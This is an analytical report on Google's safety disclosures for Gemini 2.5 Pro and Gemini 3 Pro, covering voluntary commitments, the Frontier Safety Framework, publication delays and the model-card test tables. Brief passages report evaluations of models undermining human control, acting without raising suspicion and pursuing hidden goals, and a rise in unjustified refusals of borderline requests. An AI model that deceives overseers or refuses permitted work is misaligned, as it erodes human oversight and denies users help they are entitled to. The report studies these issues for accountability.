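# The safety documents published with Gemini 3 Pro and how outsiders judged them

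## What Google had promised to publish about its models

Gemini 3 Pro is a general-purpose AI model that Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, developed and Google released on 18 November 2025. Google published a model card, which is a short public summary, and a longer report on whether the model had abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

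Google had made three voluntary promises to publish this kind of information: to the US government in July 2023, under a G7 code in October 2023, and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Critics already had these promises in mind when Gemini 3 Pro appeared, because Google had released an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025 without a safety report.

### Model cards and related documents

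Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, nearly all of them then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They pointed out that hospitals, employers and police forces were using machine-learning models that came with very little documentation. People discovered faults, such as face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women, only once the systems were in use. Under the proposal, each model would have a card of one or two pages that named the developer and version, listed intended uses and uses to avoid, described the test data, and gave separate results for groups such as different ages, sexes and skin types. One of the paper's two worked examples was a card for software that detects smiles in photographs. Cards did not have to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques.

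Google's model cards have changed because a model that writes software, answers medical questions and analyses video is harder to sum up than a smile detector, whose card can be nearly complete in two pages. On its page *Model Cards*, Google describes today's cards as technical documents mainly for developers and argues that no single format suits every model. Google DeepMind says the purpose of its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is to give "essential information", including known limitations, safety performance and the measures Google took to reduce risk.

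Some other developers publish a "system card" instead. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, a model card covers one model, while a system card covers a whole product, often several models working together, because a model's effects also depend on filters, access rules and the setting in which people use it. In everyday use the distinction has blurred, and OpenAI and Anthropic now use "system card" for the main safety document for a new release. These documents can be very long. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's work comparing AI companies, places Anthropic's biological and chemical tests of Claude 4 Opus on pages 88 to 103 of its system card. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro has a single table for all the severe risks and refers readers to a separate report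 for the rest, so a fair comparison with a system card has to include both Google documents.

Google also publishes technical reports, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) likens to academic papers. They cover a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark scores. The separate report for Gemini 3 Pro is a narrower document called an FSF report, which gives the results of testing one model under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google's own rules for severe risks.

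In April 2025 Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, alongside the model cards, and further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences" (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card*, 2025). It did not specify the interval or link it to the release of a model.

No common standard governs these documents. NTIA found that they varied so much in breadth and depth that readers struggled to compare models, or to tell whether a developer was being deliberately vague or didn't know something. Google's card for PaLM 2, an earlier language model, covered intended uses and limitations but lacked detail on training data. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method from its technical report. The closest substitute for a standard is what the developer promised to publish.

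### The White House commitments, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced a set of pledges from leading AI companies. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list the seven as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth of its eight commitments, the companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

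- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them;
- significant limitations in performance that affect what the model is suitable for;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

Adversarial testing is closely related to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful or unwanted output. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming from ordinary evaluation, which mostly checks for risks developers already know about, because red-teaming also looks for unknown ones. The White House signatories committed to red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool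 use, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal harms such as discrimination. They also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their public reports.

The pledge to publish applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023, which would cover almost every flagship model since then, or the day of each release, which would cover only a model that overtakes all its rivals. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in the Fortune article *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the state of the art in July 2023 and judged it almost certainly in scope. Even on the narrower reading, a company can hardly argue that a model it advertises as the best available is out of scope, though smaller and cheaper models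 are more likely to be.

Some of the commitments involved outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted that the companies and the administration did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The G7 code, October 2023

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed on 30 October 2023. Google was among the companies that committed to it, according to Nolan and Kahn. Under the third of its eleven actions, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems. The suggested contents closely follow the White House list, with risks to human rights added. Developers should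 also keep the reports up to date and make them clear enough for the people who build on a model or use it.

This promise is broader than the one to the White House because it has no exemption for models behind the frontier. It is also weaker, because the code is "voluntary guidance" and most of its sentences about reporting use "should".

In April 2025, Google described its compliance in answers to a questionnaire based on the code. When asked how often it updates its reports, Google said it releases an annual Responsible AI Progress Report and publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly". When asked how those reports reflect significant new releases, it described the annual report. Neither answer committed Google to publishing a document by the time a model launches.

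### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to a further set of pledges. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Google among them. The pledges cover highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A model that only matches its competitors is therefore covered, which was doubtful under the White House wording.

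Most of the eight numbered paragraphs cover how a company manages risk. Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If no safeguards could do that, it would not develop or deploy the model. It also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The last two paragraphs, on openness, matter most for judging the Gemini documents.

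In paragraph VII the companies agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the six paragraphs before it. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". Each company therefore has to weigh commercial sensitivity against the public value of disclosure, and it makes that judgment itself. If a company cannot publish more detailed information, it should still share it "as appropriate" with trusted actors, including its home government, which for Google is the United States.

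In paragraph VIII the companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the models' risks, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it. This does not require companies to involve outsiders, and under paragraph I they are only asked to consider the results of independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". A developer that used no external testers could therefore comply by saying so, but it would have a harder time claiming compliance if it declined to discuss the matter.

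The companies also affirmed a list of existing best practices, including external red-teaming and public reporting of models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The wording on public reporting comes almost directly from the White House commitments, but their explicit promise of a report for every significant release does not reappear.

The Seoul text also requires risk assessment before deployment, but paragraph VII sets no deadline for telling the public about it. The wording does not rule out publishing the assessment months after people have started using the model. Earlier publication would fit the pledge's purpose better, because outsiders cannot question a release decision they learn about afterwards. The White House and G7 texts tie reports to releases but do not fix a date either.

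It is also unclear what counts as "deployment", because the governments and companies did not define it. AI companies usually release a model in stages. They may use it internally, give it to selected testers, offer the public a preview or "experimental" version, and only later declare it generally available. Any of these steps could count as deployment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required certain safety reviews before "general availability deployment", but the equivalent passage in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later, referred to "external deployments". A public preview is an external deployment, but it would not ordinarily be called general availability.

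### The Frontier Safety Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google's version of the safety framework that the Seoul signatories agreed to publish. Google released the first version on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit pledge. The FSF covers only severe risks, and separate Google policies cover everyday harms such as hate speech and sexual content.

Its central idea is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model, without safeguards, could raise the risk of severe harm. To define one, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm, then the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3 has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. It also has two exploratory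 levels for misalignment, which here means the possibility that a model acts to undermine human control.

Several CCLs depend on "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it. For the misuse levels in version 3, uplift is measured against a world without generative AI. In practice, web search is a common baseline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, describes how the experts who red-teamed the model on CBRN risks started from a summary of what an internet user could already find. A model can therefore give accurate answers about dangerous subjects and still provide little uplift if the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

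Google tests its models periodically, so a model could reach a CCL between assessments. It therefore runs "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds, which are set below the CCL to signal that a model may reach it before the next assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would have to score about 80 on a set of hacking tasks to provide the uplift described in the cyber CCL, and that scores have been rising by 15 points between assessments. With an alert threshold of 60, a model that just missed it should reach only about 75 by the next assessment, still short of 80. If the threshold were 80, a model could score 70 without triggering an alert, and an improved version could reach 85 before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can lower the threshold or test more often.

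No test score corresponds exactly to a CCL, because a CCL is a claim about harm in the world. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google therefore does further analysis and prepares a response plan. Its staff, with outside experts if needed, judge how close the model is to the CCL itself. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL. If it had, Google would have had to prepare a "safety case", a reasoned argument that safeguards had reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and review it before external deployment.

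The framework went through three main versions before Gemini 3 Pro:

- **Version 1 (17 May 2024)** introduced the CCLs and a range of possible safeguards.
- **Version 2 (4 February 2025)** recommended a level of security against theft for models at each misuse CCL, and set out a first approach to "deceptive alignment", the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control.
- **Version 3 (22 September 2025)** governed Gemini 3 Pro. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, present its main changes as the new CCL for manipulation, a fuller account of risk assessment, and safety reviews for large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Google also narrowed its CCL definitions, including the one for CBRN, and it issued a version 3.1 in April 2026.

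None of this obliges Google to publish an FSF report. Under the disclosure section of version 3, if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities and may consider telling other organisations. The framework contains no reporting duty for a model below every CCL, which is how Google classified Gemini 3 Pro. The case for expecting a public report rested on the three voluntary promises and on Google's April 2025 statement that reports on dangerous capabilities would appear regularly.

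## March to August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro is released before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flagship model before Gemini 3 Pro, on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. Over the next 12 weeks, it published three increasingly detailed accounts of the tests and maintained throughout that it was keeping its promises. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians publicly accused Google of breaking those promises.

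### 25 March to 15 April: no published safety information

In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called the model the company's most intelligent and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". He described this first release as experimental. On the first day, people could use it in Google AI Studio, a developer tool, or with a Gemini Advanced subscription, according to Engadget's *Google releases Gemini 2.5 AI model for complex thinking*. Within days, Google opened it to everyone with the Gemini app. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* lists this among the month's achievements, and TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

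Criticism began the same week. *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than those models, it might carry the same risk, and nobody outside Google could check.

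Google first defended the delay on 2 April, when a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn at Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a model card was "forthcoming". The testing included development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team carry out to inform release decisions. In the statement as Fortune reported it, the spokesperson did not mention tests under the Frontier Safety Framework by name.

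A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a second reason. According to TIME, Doshi said the card was missing because this was an "experimental" release. She said Google would let people use the model in a limited way, improve it based on their feedback, and publish the card when it launched the production version. By then Google had already given the model to all its free users, explaining on X that it wanted to reach more people "asap", which makes her explanation less reasonable than it would be for a small trial.

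On 9 April Google had still not published the card. Nolan and Kahn had also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not answer, though it had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker rushed it to market and looked into safety afterwards. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, argued that if companies could not keep their voluntary promises, lawmakers would have to write transparency rules that companies could not avoid.

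### 16 April: the first model card

Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, described it as six pages long, and TIME described it as eight. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last containing only the end of a list, so the two publications probably counted the pages differently.

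Most of the card concerned the model's design and performance. Google described the training data in general terms, compared the model with its rivals on a full page of benchmarks, and listed suitable uses. A little over two pages covered ethics and safety. The only figures there came from automated tests of everyday harms and of the model's tone and how well it followed instructions. Google reported them as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's safety policies in text answers had fallen by 3.6 percentage points. Google did not give the underlying rates, so readers could not tell how often the model still violated the policies.

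Google gave no results on severe risks. It listed red-teaming and Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among its tests but did not report what either found, and it did not mention outside testers. It said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

In a thread on X that Kahn and Nolan quoted, Bankston called this "meager documentation" and suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until it made the model fully available. Google's stated plan to publish a detailed technical report "once per model family" fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. Bankston also worried that under this plan Google might not publish separate results for versions it later adapted to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. A Google spokesperson told the reporters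 that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

### 28 April: the dangerous-capability results

Google added the missing results to the card on 28 April, 34 days after release. TIME describes the update as a 17-page document. The 9 May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has 17 pages in total, and the dangerous-capability tests take up the last ten.

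Google had tested whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and whether it had the abilities it would need to undermine human control. It concluded that the model had reached none of the framework's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Experts found that some of the model's answers on biology and on radiological and nuclear subjects were precise and potentially usable, but that it did not reliably get a user through the hardest steps. In the tests related to deception, it solved two of five challenges that required acting without raising suspicion, and two of 11 that required understanding and altering its own situation.

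The cyber results were more concerning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the CCLs. That CCL covers models that could help cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google used exercises in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. The model reached the threshold by solving four of the 12 hardest tasks in a new set. Google rated those 12 tasks at the level of an experienced professional. It thought a revised model might reach the CCL itself within a few months, and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards and would test more often.

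People had therefore been using the model for almost five weeks before they could learn that it had set off one of Google's own warnings. The framework did not require Google to hold the model back, because it had not reached the CCL. But governments and security teams could have used the warning in March.

The update also mentioned "third party external testers" for the first time. Google did not name them or say whether any government was involved.

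In the 9 May revision, Google corrected its results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that take a skilled person several hours each. The summary table now gave an average score of 0.73, where 1 represents a good human solution, but the accompanying text still put the model's average at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. The two figures may measure different things, but Google did not explain how they were related.

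### 17 June: the technical report

On 17 June, 84 days after the first release, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally available. *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) linked to a technical report dated the same day, *Gemini 2.5* (Google, 2025). The report was on time by Google's own schedule, which tied its publication to general availability.

The report was the first document to describe the outside testing in any detail. Independent groups had looked at cyberattacks, weapons, radicalisation, harms to democracy, and the model's ability to pursue hidden goals. The group that tested chemistry and biology asked experts to play attackers with a defined mission, and found the model's instructions too general to help someone carry out such a mission. Google again did not name the groups, but it disclosed that they had mainly tested a preview version dated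 6 May, six weeks after the first release, and had not tested the final version.

In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a revised version of the report, the model solved six of the 12 hardest cyber tasks, up from four in April, but still fell short of the CCL. On RE-Bench, the best of its many attempts within a 32-hour budget scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, beating them on two problems. These best scores cannot be compared directly with the averages in the May card. Google kept the same conclusion because it had set the alert threshold above human performance, reasoning that these short, self-contained problems are unusually easy for AI.

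The everyday safety results also changed. In the first card, published in April, Google reported 4.2 points fewer violations in answers about images than with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On 9 May, after revising the tests, it reduced that improvement to 0.8 points for the same model. *Gemini 2.5* reports a rise of 1.8 points in the same comparison, although Google's reviewers found nothing egregious among the violations. Because Google had changed both the tests and the model, these figures don't establish a steady decline in safety. But people who read only the April card saw a more favorable result than Google's later results supported.

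### 29 August: the parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, had its volunteers email members of parliament about the case. On 29 August it published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the chief executive of Google DeepMind. TIME counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The online version now lists 63, some of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI campaigned against Google for much of the year. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes a demonstration over the same complaint outside the company's London office as the group's biggest yet.

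The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They rejected the "experimental" label on the grounds that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". PauseAI UK and the signatories asked Google to do three things:

- define "deployment" so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed;
- publish a specific timetable for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models;
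- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent organisations are testing the model, and exactly when.

They told Hassabis that a month after release "only a minimal 'model card' appeared", but omitted the detailed results of 28 April and the technical report of 17 June. PauseAI was more careful in its background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, where it acknowledged the later documents but objected that none of them named the testers or indicated whether governments had taken part.

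Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the ones made in Seoul. A spokesperson quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) added that UK AISI and other outside testers check its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also admitted to TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it on 25 March.

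This partly met the third request, but it came five months late and through a magazine. None of the reported replies defined deployment or gave a timetable. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that voluntary commitments were not working and that regulation should replace them. The UK had no such law. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans.

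### Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments

The charge is strongest under paragraph VIII, in which Google agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks. PauseAI called this an explicit violation because Google did not say whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. Google did explain part of the process. It disclosed in April that it used outside testers and described their work in June. The commitment does not require Google to name the testers or give dates, so the third request in the letter went beyond the Seoul text. But the commitment lists governments first among outsiders, and for five months Google did not tell the public whether any had taken part, which it could have done in a single sentence. This looks like a breach that Google partly repaired in August, unless the absence of a deadline excuses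 any delay.

It is harder to judge whether Google complied with Paragraph I, which covers assessing risks before deployment. PauseAI argued that Google violated the spirit of the paragraph by publishing its first safety report almost a month after release and leaving external testing out of it. This argument treats assessing risks and publishing the assessment as one duty, but a company can assess a risk in time and publish the assessment late. The delay matters here mainly because it may mean the assessment was unfinished when the model was released.

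Google's own documents leave that possibility open. In the April card, Google listed its Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among activities "held prior to release". In the May revision, it dropped that phrase and said its evaluations of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. The change in wording may have been purely editorial. The reasoning is also consistent with the framework, under which Google tests its models periodically. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach a CCL, as Google had expected. But a forecast from an older model is weaker evidence than a test of the new one, and most people would take a promise to assess a model before deployment to mean testing that model. Google has not published the dates of its tests, which would show whether it ran them before release.

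Under Paragraph I, companies should also consider the results of independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". Google could not have had such results from UK AISI when it released the model. It can argue that outside testing was not appropriate at that stage, but that argument is awkward for a model it advertised as the best in the world and soon gave to all its users.

The complaint about late publication falls mostly under paragraph VII, which calls for public transparency but sets no deadline. Whether the technical report was late depends on what "deployment" means and on whether readers may infer a deadline the companies left out. The report appeared on the day of general availability, which Google counted as deployment, but 12 weeks after the first public access, which the signatories counted. The signatories' definition is closer to ordinary usage, but neither the governments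 nor the companies had written it into the commitments.

### Whether the publication date matters

Some people who care about AI safety thought the campaign had picked the wrong target. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has long tracked AI companies' safety practices, wrote in an online discussion of the letter that he did not feel good about its criticism or its implied request. He argued that information about capabilities is valuable but that public release is a bad time to demand it, partly because most of the risk comes from "internal deployment", a company's use of a model in its own work. On this view, a dangerous model could do damage inside the company well before its public launch, so a report timed to the launch would come too late to help.

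Stein-Perlman also doubted that Google had broken its word, since neither the Seoul nor the White House text set a publication date, and he thought Google was, at worst, the third-best company at publishing test results. Other companies had certainly lapsed. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, according to TIME. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI would publish none for GPT-4.1, which the company called "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one. TIME reported that xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4 when the parliamentarians' letter appeared.

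Other participants answered that a promise to inform the public means informing it in time to be useful. They agreed that openness about internal use might be worth more, but Google had made its promise about the models it releases, and overlooking a breach would teach companies that they could break such commitments without consequences. One of them said the month's delay mattered mainly because it suggested that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release, and had not involved outsiders at all, when it had committed to assessing risks before deployment. Stein-Perlman conceded that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, and added that perhaps he just didn't care much about these particular ones.

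The restated complaint is better because it concerns what Google knew when it decided to release the model. Its claim about external testing is probably right. Google has confirmed that UK AISI got involved late, and the only outside tests it gave dates for were on the May version, although it has never said that no outsider saw the model before 25 March. The claim about Google's internal tests has weaker support, because it is inferred from a delay and some changed wording.

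Another participant in the same discussion preferred a deadline of a month after release to requiring a full report on launch day. They expected the stricter rule to make companies rush their tests and safety staff neglect more important work. The corrections Google had to make in May are some evidence for this concern. Google would still have missed part of a one-month deadline. The first card would have met it, but the dangerous-capability results, including the cyber alert, would have been three days late.

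## 18 November 2025: the Gemini 3 Pro model card and its timing

Google published both safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model. The model card came out a few hours early, apparently by accident.

### The order of events on launch day

On the morning of 18 November, people found the card as a PDF at one of Google's own web addresses. The Internet Archive saved a copy at 11:11 UTC. In an online discussion of the card, the commenter who posted the archive link thought Google had published the file early by mistake, and noted that it was already gone. Someone else posted a mirror of the text at 12:16 UTC, with a note that Google had withdrawn the original. Kellogg (2025) recorded the same sequence of leak, dead link and official launch in the Bluesky thread *Gemini 3 model card leaked*. Fortune published Goldman's (2025) report on the launch, *Google releases its heavily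 hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, at 11:00 New York time (16:00 UTC), almost five hours after the Internet Archive saved its copy.

Google had evidently planned to release Google DeepMind's card on 18 November, so the leak did not push the company into publishing. In a second discussion of the card, a reader gave the PDF's internal title as "External Model Card - November 18, 2025 - v2". BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025) warned that the benchmark scores might change in the final card, but Google quoted the same scores at the launch.

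The FSF report is harder to date because its cover gives only "November 2025", but it was public on launch day. The leaked card had already referred readers to it by name. The Stack, a technology news site, linked to the report and quoted it in a story that described the launch as happening "today".

| First publication of | Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 25 March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, released 18 November 2025 |
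|---|---|---|
| Model card | 16 April (22 days later) | Same day |
| Results of severe-risk tests | 28 April (34 days later) | Same day |
| Description of outside tests | 17 June (84 days later) | Same day |
| Names of some outside testers | August (about five months later) | Same day |

The second row matters most because it shows that both models reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. This time, a company worried about its defences could read the warning on the day the model was released.

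### Preview status and the parliamentarians' requests

Google could have repeated its spring defence that a model card was due only with the production version, since Gemini 3 Pro was not a production version either. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Google was releasing it "in preview". They made it available to everyone in the Gemini app, which had more than 650 million monthly users, and to developers, businesses and paying subscribers in Search. Google had never before put a new Gemini model into Search on the day of its release.

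Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* page lists only one version, a "public preview" with a discontinuation date of 26 March 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* page for developers now lists that version as shut down. Google seems to have retired the model from its developer services without ever declaring it generally available there. The rule Google described in the spring might therefore never have required it to publish the model card.

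By publishing its documents with the preview, Google acted as if it accepted the definition of deployment in the parliamentarians' letter, which PauseAI had published in August. Its written policy moved only partway toward that definition. In the FSF report, Google DeepMind says it runs its early warning tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, and that it judged Gemini 3 Pro acceptable for deployment. It was about to release a preview, so it was counting a preview as a deployment. But that passage covers when Google tests a model, and does not define "deployment" or settle when the public should see the results.

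Google also met any reasonable version of the timetable the letter had requested. Publishing on launch day is much better for readers than the old schedule, but neither the launch post nor the card includes a commitment to meet the timetable again. The card omits a sentence from the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Google promised a detailed technical report after general availability. Readers would have had to wait for that report, but outsiders could check whether Google kept its promise.

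### What is new in the card, and what is missing

The card has eight numbered pages. Google DeepMind says in the introduction that the card contains more essential information than earlier cards, and mentions training data, distribution and intended uses. The card does contain more of this information than the May card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The section on data has grown most. In May, Google listed the kinds of material it used, such as web documents, code, images, audio and video. It now also says where the material came from:

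- public datasets that anyone can download;
- pages collected by web crawlers;
- data licensed from other companies;
- data from users of Google's products, including their interactions with the model, subject to its terms, privacy policy and user controls "where appropriate";
- data from Google's own operations and workforce;
- synthetic data, which AI systems generate.

Google adds that it honours robots.txt, the file websites use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and that it filters out pornographic and violent material and content that breaks laws on child sexual abuse. It does not name any dataset or say how much each source contributed, so readers cannot tell whether user data made up a small or large part of the total.

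The card describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so a developer can enlarge the model without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each answer. Gemini 3 Pro accepts text, images, audio and video, up to about a million tokens at once, and replies in text. Google credits changes to the architecture for much of the improvement over earlier models but doesn't describe those changes. It also says that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so older models' test results are a weaker guide to its safety.

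A new section on distribution names the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, Google's cloud and developer services, and Antigravity, a programming tool that Google launched the same day. Another new passage lists prohibited uses, including illegal activity, breaking into computer systems and spreading misinformation.

Google still leaves out the figures that would show the scale of the project: the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns), the quantity of training data, the amount of computing power and the length of the training run. Under the heading "Implementation and Sustainability", it names its own TPU chips and says their efficiency is consistent with its commitment to operate sustainably, but gives no figure for energy use.

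The Gemini 3 Pro card also omits the May card's warning that Gemini 2.5 Pro could struggle with causal understanding, complex logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning. The limitations it does list are hallucinations (confident false statements), occasional slowness or timeouts, and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The new model may have overcome the old weaknesses, but Google does not claim that it has.

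The November card is also vaguer about who approved the release. The May card named the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that reviewed the test results and made release decisions. It also described "assurance evaluations", whose prompts Google hid from the model's developers so that they could not train the model to pass. The November card mentions neither, and Google says there only that "Ethics & Safety Reviews" took place before release. Google may have kept both, but readers can't tell from the card.

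### The automated safety tests

Google's content policies for Gemini cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, and dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide. To check whether a model follows them, Google gives it a set of prompts and has software grade the answers. The card reports how Gemini 3 Pro's results differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

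| Test | What it measures | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | Policy violations in answers to text | −10.4% | Better |
| Multilingual safety | Policy violations across several languages | +0.2% | Slightly worse |
| Image to text safety | Policy violations in answers about images | +3.1% | Worse |
| Tone | How objective the model sounds when it refuses | +7.9% | Better |
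| Unjustified refusals | Refusals of borderline requests it could safely answer | +3.7% | Worse |

The plus and minus signs in the table are easy to misread. Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but a plus is a regression in the first three rows and an improvement in the row for tone. For the first three rows, Google explained in the May card that a decrease means the model broke the rules less often, but it did not repeat this in November. The new card's footnote explains the sign for tone and for following instructions, although the table has no row for following instructions.

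The last row is the most confusing. Its rise seems to show a deterioration, although Google describes the row as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe". Google labelled the row "non-egregious", as it did the two safety rows that got worse, and the same row in a later card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, carries the note "Lower is better". The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 3*, also took the figure as a deterioration. In May, Google had named excessive refusals as one of the main safety limitations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dropped that warning for Gemini 3 Pro, even though its own test suggests the problem had grown.

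"Non-egregious" describes how serious the failures were. Google's staff reviewed the answers the software had flagged and concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false alarms or not egregious. This matters because a small rise in mildly inappropriate answers is very different from a small rise in instructions for hurting people. But Google does not define "egregious" or say how many answers its staff read, and "overwhelmingly" allows for exceptions. The label makes less sense for refusals, where the fault is too much caution.

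As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google does not publish the rates behind the changes. It calls the figures an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which presumably means percentage points. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have violated the policies on at least 10.4% of the text prompts, since the new model's rate cannot be below zero. Developers usually choose difficult prompts for such tests, so the rate in everyday use was probably much lower. The new model's rate on this test would be 1.6% if the old model's was 12%, but 29.6% if it was 40%. In the image test, a rise of 3.1 points would quadruple the failures if the old rate was 1%, but increase them by only about a tenth if it was 30%.

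The model card also omits the number of prompts. Google says it expects some variation in these tests, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether the 0.2-point change in the multilingual test is more than chance.

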